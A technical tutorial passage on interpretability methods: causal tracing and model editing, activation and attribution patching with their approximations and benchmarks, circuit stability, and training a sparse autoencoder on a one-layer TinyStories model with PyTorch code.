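Restoring a window of layers tests their combined effect, so it doesn't show that the layer in the middle is important. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window with the summed effects of patching its layers one at a time. In Meng and colleagues' original setting, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the corresponding sums. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

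The Paris example shows one way this can happen. Restoring all three components raises the probability by 98 points, although their separate effects add up to only about 5, whereas with logit difference the joint effect equals the sum. But Zhang and Nanda usually found a gap of at least 20% with other metrics too, so the use of probability doesn't fully explain it. A window also prevents corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and several MLPs may compute something together that none computes alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

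### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second weight matrix W of one middle-layer MLP. It first computes k, the average of the MLP's neuron activations at the subject's last token. It then searches for an output v that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. Finally, it adds the product of two vectors, a and b, to the matrix:

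new W = W + abᵀ, chosen so that (new W)k = v

The choice of a and b also keeps the effect on other inputs small. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the layers that tracing picks out for a fact are also the best ones to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each with windows of five MLPs, and edited each at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

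They also tried to predict an edit's success from the layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need care because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variance between layers therefore probably comes from the last layer, and success at the others varied too little for tracing to explain much. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variance in these tests, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

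In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact during a forward pass, but editing depends on where a change can override that information. An edit at one layer may override what many other layers contribute.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposed a mechanism for this. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction in an MLP's neuron activations could change the model's answer, even where replacing all of that MLP's neuron activations did almost nothing. The patch activated a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov et al. also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, so it can succeed in an MLP that plays no part in recalling the fact.

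A test on a different behaviour supports the same caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained edits to attention heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 of them, to make its answers as truthful as possible. Editing 16 heads chosen using probes worked about as well as training that could change every head, but so did editing 16 random heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits worked as well. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that its location normally produces the behaviour.

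### Tracing facts in newer models

Later studies also found that the traced location depends on the model and the wording. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had larger effects than the MLPs. The study used only 100 facts per model, and kept noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. Cutting off the attention layers that seemed important barely reduced the effect, which conflicted with the tracing results. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the cutting method, and a stricter method supported their conclusion.

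Results for a single fact can vary just as much. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model, depending on which of three phrasings the prompt used.

Causal tracing remains common in work on editing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose which layers to edit in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models, and finds that instruction tuning moves the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. It is safer to choose layers by editing at each candidate and comparing the results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and finds that the correlation between traced layers and the best layers to edit is 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces causal tracing on Gemma 2 2B, still with windows of ten layers, but also tests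 eight candidate bands of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

### Rhymes and confidence intervals

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) investigated whether models prepare a rhyme before they write the line that contains it. Ma and Rui patched Gemma 3 models, Llama 3 models, and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One clean prompt had the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and its corrupted version ended in "fear". They put an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and let the model write the next line. If it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had changed the rhyme.

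The measure was the share of completions that rhymed with the corrupted word. For each layer, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 completions per pair. Patching the last word of the line had these effects in the four largest Qwen3 models, each at its best layer:

| Model | Share of rhymes changed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.72 |
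| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.97 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because Ma and Rui treated the five pairs as the independent observations rather than the 100 completions. If a patch works well for "fright" and "fear", it will probably work in most of the 20 completions for that pair. To compute each interval, they drew five pairs at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, took the average, and did this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of those averages. Treating the 100 completions as independent would have given Qwen3 32B an interval of about 0.65 to 0.82, less than half as wide.

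The intervals are too wide to establish Ma and Rui's claim that the effect rises smoothly from 8B to 32B. The difference between positions is much clearer. Patching the line break instead of the last word had little or no effect in any Qwen3 model, although probes could decode information about the coming rhyme from the line break in the larger models. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break changed 63% of rhymes (48% to 78%).

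Patching any one attention head at Gemma's line break had no measurable effect, but patching five together changed 46% of rhymes. Ma and Rui chose the five by how strongly they attended to the rhyme word, and patching random sets of heads had no effect in a related test. They also replaced the last word's activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

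### Corruptions that change the prompt's length

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models still answer correctly when part of the prompt is damaged. They tested five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters, or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletions and insertions shift all later tokens, so they patched only prompts with replaced words or scrambled letters. These changes can also alter the number of tokens, so they dropped every pair of original and damaged prompts whose token counts differed.

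In early layers, restoring the damaged positions had the largest effects. In later layers, restoring the undamaged positions mattered more, especially the final position. These results cover only damage that keeps the input length unchanged, and the examples tested may be unusual even for that kind. A model may recover differently from damage that changes the length, such as a missing word.

Their metric, the absolute change in the right answer's logit, also limits the conclusion. It counts a patch that lowers the logit by 1 the same as one that raises it by 1. The results show where restored activations affect the answer, but not whether each change helps.

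### Planning an experiment

It makes sense to start with prompts the model answers correctly, since otherwise there is no behaviour to restore. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which traces facts that change over time, applies this filter and keeps 533 records. Using several phrasings of each fact helps to separate properties of the fact from those of the sentence.

The corrupted prompt should normally replace the key word with a similar word that has the same number of tokens. If no such word exists, noise is a fallback, provided it lowers performance enough to leave room for recovery. When a prompt has several key words, it helps to corrupt different ones in turn. In the name-prediction task, Zhang and Nanda's patching detected only one of the three name movers when they replaced the second mention of the subject, but all three when they replaced the first two names.

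For a one-token answer, the best metrics are usually the logit difference and the two logits separately. For longer outputs, such as a line of verse, the share of completions that show the behaviour is easier to interpret. But when that share is close to zero, it can miss small contributions and components that suppress the behaviour, as probability can.

For the sample size, the number of different prompt pairs matters most. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so halving the width for Qwen3 32B would take about 20 pairs instead of five. More completions from the same five pairs would help much less. The following function computes an interval for the recovered fraction by resampling pairs:

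```python
import numpy as np

def interval(clean, corrupt, patched, n=10_000):
    # each argument holds one average score per prompt pair
    scores = np.array([clean, corrupt, patched])
    pairs = scores.shape[1]
    draw = np.random.default_rng(0).integers(pairs, size=(n, pairs))
    c, k, p = scores[:, draw].mean(axis=2)
    return np.percentile((p - k) / (c - k), [2.5, 97.5])
```

With very few pairs, such an interval can be misleadingly narrow. At the line break in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Ma and Rui's patches changed no rhymes even at their best layers, so every resample gave zero and the interval was 0 to 0. That doesn't rule out an effect on other prompts. If the patch worked for 45% of all pairs, it would still fail on all five pairs in a random sample about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

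Picking the best of many layers creates the opposite problem, because the highest result is probably partly due to luck. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the layer with one set of pairs and measuring its effect with another.

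## Approximating thousands of patches with one gradient

An exact patching sweep needs a forward pass for every activation it tests. The name-prediction prompt has 15 tokens, including the start-of-text token that TransformerLens adds, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 forward passes. That is manageable for one pair of prompts in a small model, but larger models and longer prompts need many more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

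Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. In training, the backward pass computes the gradient for each weight. The same computation can give the gradient for each activation, which is how fast the metric would change if that activation changed slightly.

### Deriving the estimate

Let M be the metric, such as a logit difference, let a be an activation in the run being patched, and let a′ be the matching activation from the other run. Exact patching measures M(a′) − M(a). If M were a straight-line function of the activation, the gradient at a would be enough to work out this change:

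M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The gradient has to come from the run being patched, which is the corrupted run in denoising and the clean run in noising. One forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes instead of 2,160.

The code below estimates the denoising effect of every head at every position. It reuses the variables from the name-prediction sweep, including `heads`, which holds the clean head outputs.

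```python
acts = []

def keep(module, args):
    acts.append(args[0])

with torch.enable_grad():
    handles = [layer.attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(keep)
               for layer in layers]
    last = model(corrupt).logits[0, -1]
    grads = torch.autograd.grad(last[mary] - last[john], acts)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

estimate = torch.stack([
    ((heads[i] - acts[i]) * grads[i]).reshape(n, 12, 64).sum(-1)
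    for i in range(12)])                    # layer x position x head
fraction = estimate.sum(1) / (clean_score - corrupt_score)
```

The setup code turned gradients off, so this code has to turn them back on. The last line adds up each head's estimates over all positions, which is valid because the estimate is linear. The result has the same layout as `by_head`, the table of exact results, so the two are easy to compare.

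### From components to edges

The same idea works for edges, the connections between components. A component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so replacing only what sender u contributes to receiver v changes v's input by u′ − u. The estimated effect is

(u′ − u) · (gradient of M with respect to v's input)

This is a linear version of path patching, called edge attribution patching (EAP). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The three passes are enough to score every edge, because each score is a dot product of two saved vectors.

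### Comparison with exact patching

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads, attention layers and all MLPs except the first, and for queries, keys, values and attention patterns. The edge version recovered some of the known circuit's connections, including those from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name movers' queries.

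The estimates were poor for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Nanda suggests that the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding table. If so, its output would jump between values for different tokens, and a linear approximation would fit it poorly.

Normalisation is the main problem for the residual stream. Suppose the stream is two numbers, (x, y), which the model divides by the vector's length, and the metric is the second normalised number minus the first. Patching (0, 1) over (1, 0) moves the metric from −1 to 1, a change of 2. But the gradient with respect to x is 0 at (1, 0), because a small increase in x lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the estimated change is only 1. Holding the length fixed when computing the gradient gives the correct answer here, and Nanda recommends this for large activations.

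### Saturated functions and cancelling effects

The estimate can also miss an effect almost completely. Suppose a patch moves the input of a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), from −5 to 5. The output rises from 0.007 to 0.993, a change of about 0.99. But the slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0066, or about 0.07. The gradient is taken at −5, where the curve is nearly flat, so it doesn't reflect the steep rise around 0.

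Attention weights behave this way. If only one key changes, a head's weight on that token is a sigmoid of the attention score, up to a constant shift. A patch that switches a head's attention from one token to another can therefore look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia 12B, an open model built for research, even though Nanda's estimates for queries and keys had been good in GPT-2 small.

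Overestimates are less serious. Moving the same sigmoid's input from 0 to 10 changes its output by 0.5, but the gradient estimate is 2.5. An exact patch would quickly reveal this error, whereas a component with a falsely low estimate may never get an exact patch.

The gradient estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to the metric directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

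### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues combine a repair for each problem in a method called AtP\*. For saturated attention, they compute the change in the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. The steps for a query are:

1. Run both prompts and save the queries and keys.
2. Combine the query from the other prompt with the original run's keys, and compute the resulting attention weights.
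3. Subtract the original weights, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

In the sigmoid example, step 3 would use the true change of 0.99. Keys are more complicated to correct because each key affects the attention of every later position, but correcting all queries and keys together still takes less compute than two forward passes.

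To correct for cancellation, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. It divides by L − 1 rather than L because one of the passes blocks the component's own layer.

Suppose the head in the cancellation example is in a 12-layer model. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the head is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

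Kramár and colleagues evaluated the methods by running exact patching on components in the order each method ranked them, and counting the forward passes needed to find the most important ones. On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in random groups, and the repairs improved it further. GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but for a larger set, only the attention repair for heads and the plain estimate for neurons.

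### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues deal with flat regions by taking the gradient at several points between the two runs. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every component.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings in several proportions. Hanna and colleagues use five steps from one prompt to the other.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and average the gradients at each component's input.
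4. Take the dot product of this average with the change in the sender's output.

If we move the sigmoid's input from −5 to 5 in five steps, we take the gradient at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. These gradients average 0.098, and multiplying by the distance of 10 gives an estimate of 0.98, close to the true change of 0.99.

The method's blended inputs also let it use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Plain EAP can't use this metric because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched run, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

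Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. With the task's own metric, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), where EAP's circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. Nanda's comparison had also found problems with this MLP.

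On the indirect object task, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by exact patching soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were also not consistently closer to the exact scores. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better.

EAP-IG blends the inputs in equal steps, but an activation deep in the model may barely change for four steps and then jump in the fifth. Most of the gradients in the average then come from steps where the activation barely changed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply each gradient by the activation's change in that step. This takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, and the circuits have similar faithfulness.

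### Flagging an unreliable estimate

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a reliability score based on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along the patch. Half the curvature times the squared size of the patch gives a correction to the estimate, and the score is the size of that correction divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 or above means the estimate may be badly wrong. In the sigmoid example, the correction is 0.33, so the score is about 5. Adding the correction raises the estimate only from 0.07 to 0.39, which is why Zhang and Wang also offer a version that splits the patch into smaller steps.

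They argue that repairs like AtP\* are incomplete because most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinearity next to the patched component. Correcting MLP neurons with only the curvature of their own activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. This result is good evidence about neurons, but the experiment doesn't test AtP\*'s exact recalculation of attention weights.

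The score's practical value is less clear for single heads. Zhang and Wang's algorithm processes one component at a time, with one forward pass and two backward passes for each. Patching a head exactly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error.

### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared ways of finding circuits on four tasks. Each method ranks the edges or components of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from the ranking, starting at 0.1% of the edges. It measures the faithfulness of each circuit and averages the distance from 1 over all sizes. A score of 0 is best. Some of the results:

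| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
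| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with blended inputs best on average, though plain EAP did slightly better on the science questions. Methods that select whole components score badly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

The weak results for exact patching on Qwen2.5 are surprising, since the other methods approximate it. Exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests edges one at a time, while a circuit test replaces thousands together, so exact scores for individual edges don't guarantee a good circuit.

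A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the successful entries averaged the scores of several methods or dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts. The gains on this measure were small and uneven. For GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, the entry that dropped unstable edges scored 0.02, an improvement on the 0.03 from EAP-IG with blended inputs, but it did worse on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

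### Different prompts, different circuits

Ranking methods does not show whether any one of them would find the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, began by measuring how much each edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

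They then drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that average, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks for Gemma 2 2B.

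Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, some variants of EAP found circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit for the same task was below 0.1. These circuits had at most 33 edges, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap a lot. On the indirect object task, they also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would be poor circuits even if they were stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

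Some of the variation reflects real differences in what the model does. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. More prompts would not remove this variation, because averaging over both templates mixes two circuits. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, possibly because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

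### From a shortlist to a confirmed result

It is safest to use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then confirm each item by exact patching. Exactly patching the top 50 of the 2,160 combinations of head and position takes 50 forward passes per pair of prompts. With several pairs, it helps to average the absolute values of the estimates, so that a head's positive effect on one prompt doesn't cancel its negative effect on another. The residual stream doesn't need a shortlist, because patching it exactly after each of 12 layers at 15 positions takes only 180 runs.

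Exact patching removes false positives from the list but can't recover a component that was left off it. To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components not on the list. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't, and use the difference to set an upper limit on the effect an omitted component could have. If that limit is as large as the effects of the components on the list, the list is too short.

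For a circuit, the experimenter should also repeat the search on resampled prompts, separately for each template, and then test the recurring edges as a group for faithfulness.

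## Training a first sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model

Patching can show that an MLP's output matters to a prediction, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help interpret that output. Training a small SAE is a good way to learn where its latents come from and how far to trust them. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, includes a suitable example.

The model in the example, `tiny-stories-1L-21M`, has one layer and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. The SAE learns to rebuild the output of the model's only MLP, a vector of 1,024 numbers at each token, from 16,384 latents. The settings determine the size of the job:

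| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen | 30,000 steps × 4,096 | 122,880,000 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 2 × 1,024 × 16,384 | 33,554,432 |
| Biases | 16,384 + 1,024 | 17,408 |
| All parameters | | 33,571,840 |
| Activations in the buffer | 64 batches × 16 texts × 256 tokens | 262,144 |
| Memory for the buffer | 262,144 × 1,024 × 4 bytes | 1 GiB |

The buffer holds activations that the SAE has not yet trained on. Its size in this run follows the formula in SAELens' example of a custom training script. Storing the activations of all 123 million tokens would take about 500 GB, so the run computes them during training.

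SAELens labels this kind of SAE "legacy", because SAEs with newer activation functions do better, but still recommends it for learning the basics.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the MLP output at one token. The encoder turns it into 16,384 latent values, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each latent has its own encoder vector, a row of Wₑ, and its own decoder vector, a column of W_d. The encoder first subtracts the bias b_d from the input, because b_d covers whatever all activations have in common. It then takes the dot product of the result with each encoder vector, adds a separate bias and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its decoder vector and adds up the results.

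Training minimises the average over tokens of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄)

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a coefficient λ, which the tutorial sets to 5. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the input exactly with 2,048 latents, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each coordinate, and these latents would be no easier to interpret than the original coordinates.

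Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a count doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so it gives the optimiser no gradient. The sum of the latents' values does provide a gradient, and penalising it still favours using few latents. Suppose an activation has length 5. One latent pointing in its direction can represent it with a value of 5, while two latents at right angles to each other might need values of 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ with one latent and 7λ with two.

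Coefficients from different codebases are hard to compare because some sum the squared error over the vector's elements and others average it. Bricken and colleagues, whose 2023 study this kind of run follows, averaged it and used a coefficient of 0.004 for their largest SAE. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, a coefficient of 5 with the summed error is equivalent to 5 / 1,024, or about 0.005, with the averaged error.

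### Controlling the decoder's scale

Training could bring the penalty in the loss close to zero without switching off a single latent, by repeatedly halving each latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder vector. Each repetition halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Bricken and colleagues close the loophole by keeping every decoder vector at length 1. The training code divides each vector by its length after every update. Stevens points out in *Training SAEs* that the fixed length also makes the values of different latents comparable.

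Rescaling interferes slightly with Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. The part of the gradient that points along a decoder vector only changes the vector's length. Rescaling undoes that change, but Adam's averages still include that part of the gradient. Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by removing it before each update. Other implementations let the lengths vary and multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder vector in the penalty, which removes the advantage of long vectors.

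### Why L1 shrinks the latents

The penalty also makes the active latents too weak. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and its correct value is a. As a function of the value f that the SAE gives it, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

For a single latent with correct value a and activation f ≥ 0, the squared error plus the sparsity penalty is (a − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so with λ = 5 the activation comes out 2.5 too low. If the correct value is 10, an activation of 10 gives a loss of 0 + 50 = 50, while an activation of 7.5 gives 6.25 + 37.5 = 43.75. If the correct value is below 2.5, the loss is lowest when the latent is off.

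The penalty can make reconstructions much too short. The tutorial scales activations to an average length of about 32. If such an activation were the sum of 30 equally strong latents at right angles to each other, each latent should have a value of about 5.8. The penalty would reduce each value to 3.3, so the reconstruction would be only 57% as long as the original activation.

More training can't correct this, because the shrunken values minimise the loss. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but leaves more latents active. Researchers developed the newer activation functions in the next section partly to avoid this trade-off.

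### The training loop

The run consists of these steps:

1. **Collect activations.** The model reads 16 texts of 256 tokens each, and a hook saves the MLP output at all 4,096 tokens. The model's own weights never change.
2. **Shuffle across texts.** When the buffer is full, SAELens shuffles it and hands out half of its contents, which here makes 32 batches of 4,096. It then refills the buffer with new activations and shuffles again. Each batch therefore mixes tokens from many texts.
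3. **Normalise.** SAELens estimates a single constant and multiplies every activation by it, to bring the average length to about √1,024 = 32.
4. **Initialise the weights.** This happens once, before the first update.
5. **Warm up the penalty.** λ rises in a straight line from 0 to 5 over the first 1,500 steps.
6. **Update.** The SAE rebuilds a batch, and Adam adjusts the weights to lower the loss, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
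7. **Decay the learning rate.** Over the last 6,000 steps, the learning rate falls in a straight line.

Steps 4 to 7 look like this in plain PyTorch:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

d, m, steps = 1024, 16_384, 30_000

class SAE(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        w = nn.functional.normalize(torch.randn(m, d), dim=1)
        self.dec = nn.Parameter(w)            # one row per latent
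        self.enc = nn.Parameter(w.T / 8)
        self.b_enc = nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(m))
        self.b_dec = nn.Parameter(torch.zeros(d))

    def forward(self, x):
        f = torch.relu((x - self.b_dec) @ self.enc + self.b_enc)
        return f, f @ self.dec + self.b_dec

torch.set_grad_enabled(True)
sae = SAE()
opt = torch.optim.Adam(sae.parameters())

for step in range(steps):
    x = scale * next(activations)             # 4,096 x 1,024
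    f, x_hat = sae(x)
    error = (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum(1).mean()
    coefficient = 5 * min(1, step / 1_500)
    loss = error + coefficient * f.sum(1).mean()

    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    g, w = sae.dec.grad, sae.dec.data
    g -= (g * w).sum(1, keepdim=True) * w     # drop changes of length
    opt.param_groups[0]["lr"] = 5e-5 * min(1, (steps - step) / 6_000)
    opt.step()
    w /= w.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
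```

Here `activations` stands for the shuffled buffer, which should run the model with gradients off, and `scale` for the constant from step 3.

Normalising activations matters because the two parts of the loss grow at different rates. If activations double in size, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the error. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes 12 SAEs, one per layer, all trained with the same λ. The average number of active latents rose from 12 in the first SAE to 71 in the tenth. Part of the rise probably came from residual stream activations growing from layer to layer.

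The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder scaled by 1/8, so each latent begins by detecting the direction it writes. The scaling is needed because about half of the 16,384 random directions will be active, which would otherwise make the first reconstructions about eight times too large. The encoder and decoder vectors then diverge during training. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their study, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. He suggests that the encoder vector tilts away from similar latents to reduce false activations, while the decoder vector stays close to the direction it has to reconstruct.

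Bricken and colleagues initialize the decoder bias to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Stevens initializes it to zero, as the code above does.

Warming up the penalty protects latents early in training, when their directions are still mostly random. The full penalty could switch many of them off before they learn anything useful, and a latent that is off on every token receives no gradient that could turn it back on. The case for decaying the learning rate at the end of training is weaker. Bricken and colleagues found that it made no difference, but according to Stevens, Anthropic now does it over the last 20% of training, as does the tutorial.

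### Measuring quality

L0 is the average number of latents with a non-zero value on a token. It measures sparsity directly, unlike the L1 penalty, which also depends on how large the values are.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation between activations the SAE reproduces. With x̄ for the average activation, and both sums running over many tokens:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

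It is easy to forget to subtract the average activation when calculating the fraction of variance explained, and this inflates the result. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 900, the variation around it adds 100, and the SAE's squared error is 20. The correct figure is 1 − 20/100 = 80%. Without the subtraction, it would be 1 − 20/1,000 = 98%, mostly because the SAE reproduces a constant.

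Neither measure reveals whether the SAE keeps the information the model needs. To test this, the experimenter replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction on held-out text and measures the model's loss in predicting the next token. Recovered loss compares this with the loss when the activation is zero, a formula that Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, also uses:

recovered loss = (zeroed − SAE) / (zeroed − original)

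The result can sound better than it is. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 on ordinary text, and with the weakest of the 12 SAEs in place this rises to nearly 3.6. Suppose that zeroing the activation would raise it to 10.3. Then

recovered loss = (10.3 − 3.6) / (10.3 − 3.3) = 6.7 / 7.0 = 96%

But a rise of 0.3 is large. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a rise of 0.3 multiplies p by e^−0.3, or about 0.74, on a typical token.

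The percentage is high because the baseline is so poor. Choosing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens with equal probability gives a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 10.3 is barely better than guessing. If a gentler baseline, such as replacing each activation with the average, gave a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would recover only 1.4 / 1.7 = 82%. It is best to report the losses alongside any percentage.

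In the TinyStories model, zeroing the MLP output leaves the embeddings and attention intact, so the baseline should be less extreme. Even so, Bricken and colleagues regard such percentages as overestimates. They found that a transformer trained with a much smaller MLP could reach similarly high ones.

Explained variance and loss can also rank SAEs differently. Among the GPT-2 SAEs, the layer 3 SAE explains 97% of the variance and gives a loss of 3.48, while the layer 9 SAE explains only 92% but gives a slightly lower loss of 3.45. Some of the variation that an SAE misses evidently matters much more to the model than the rest.

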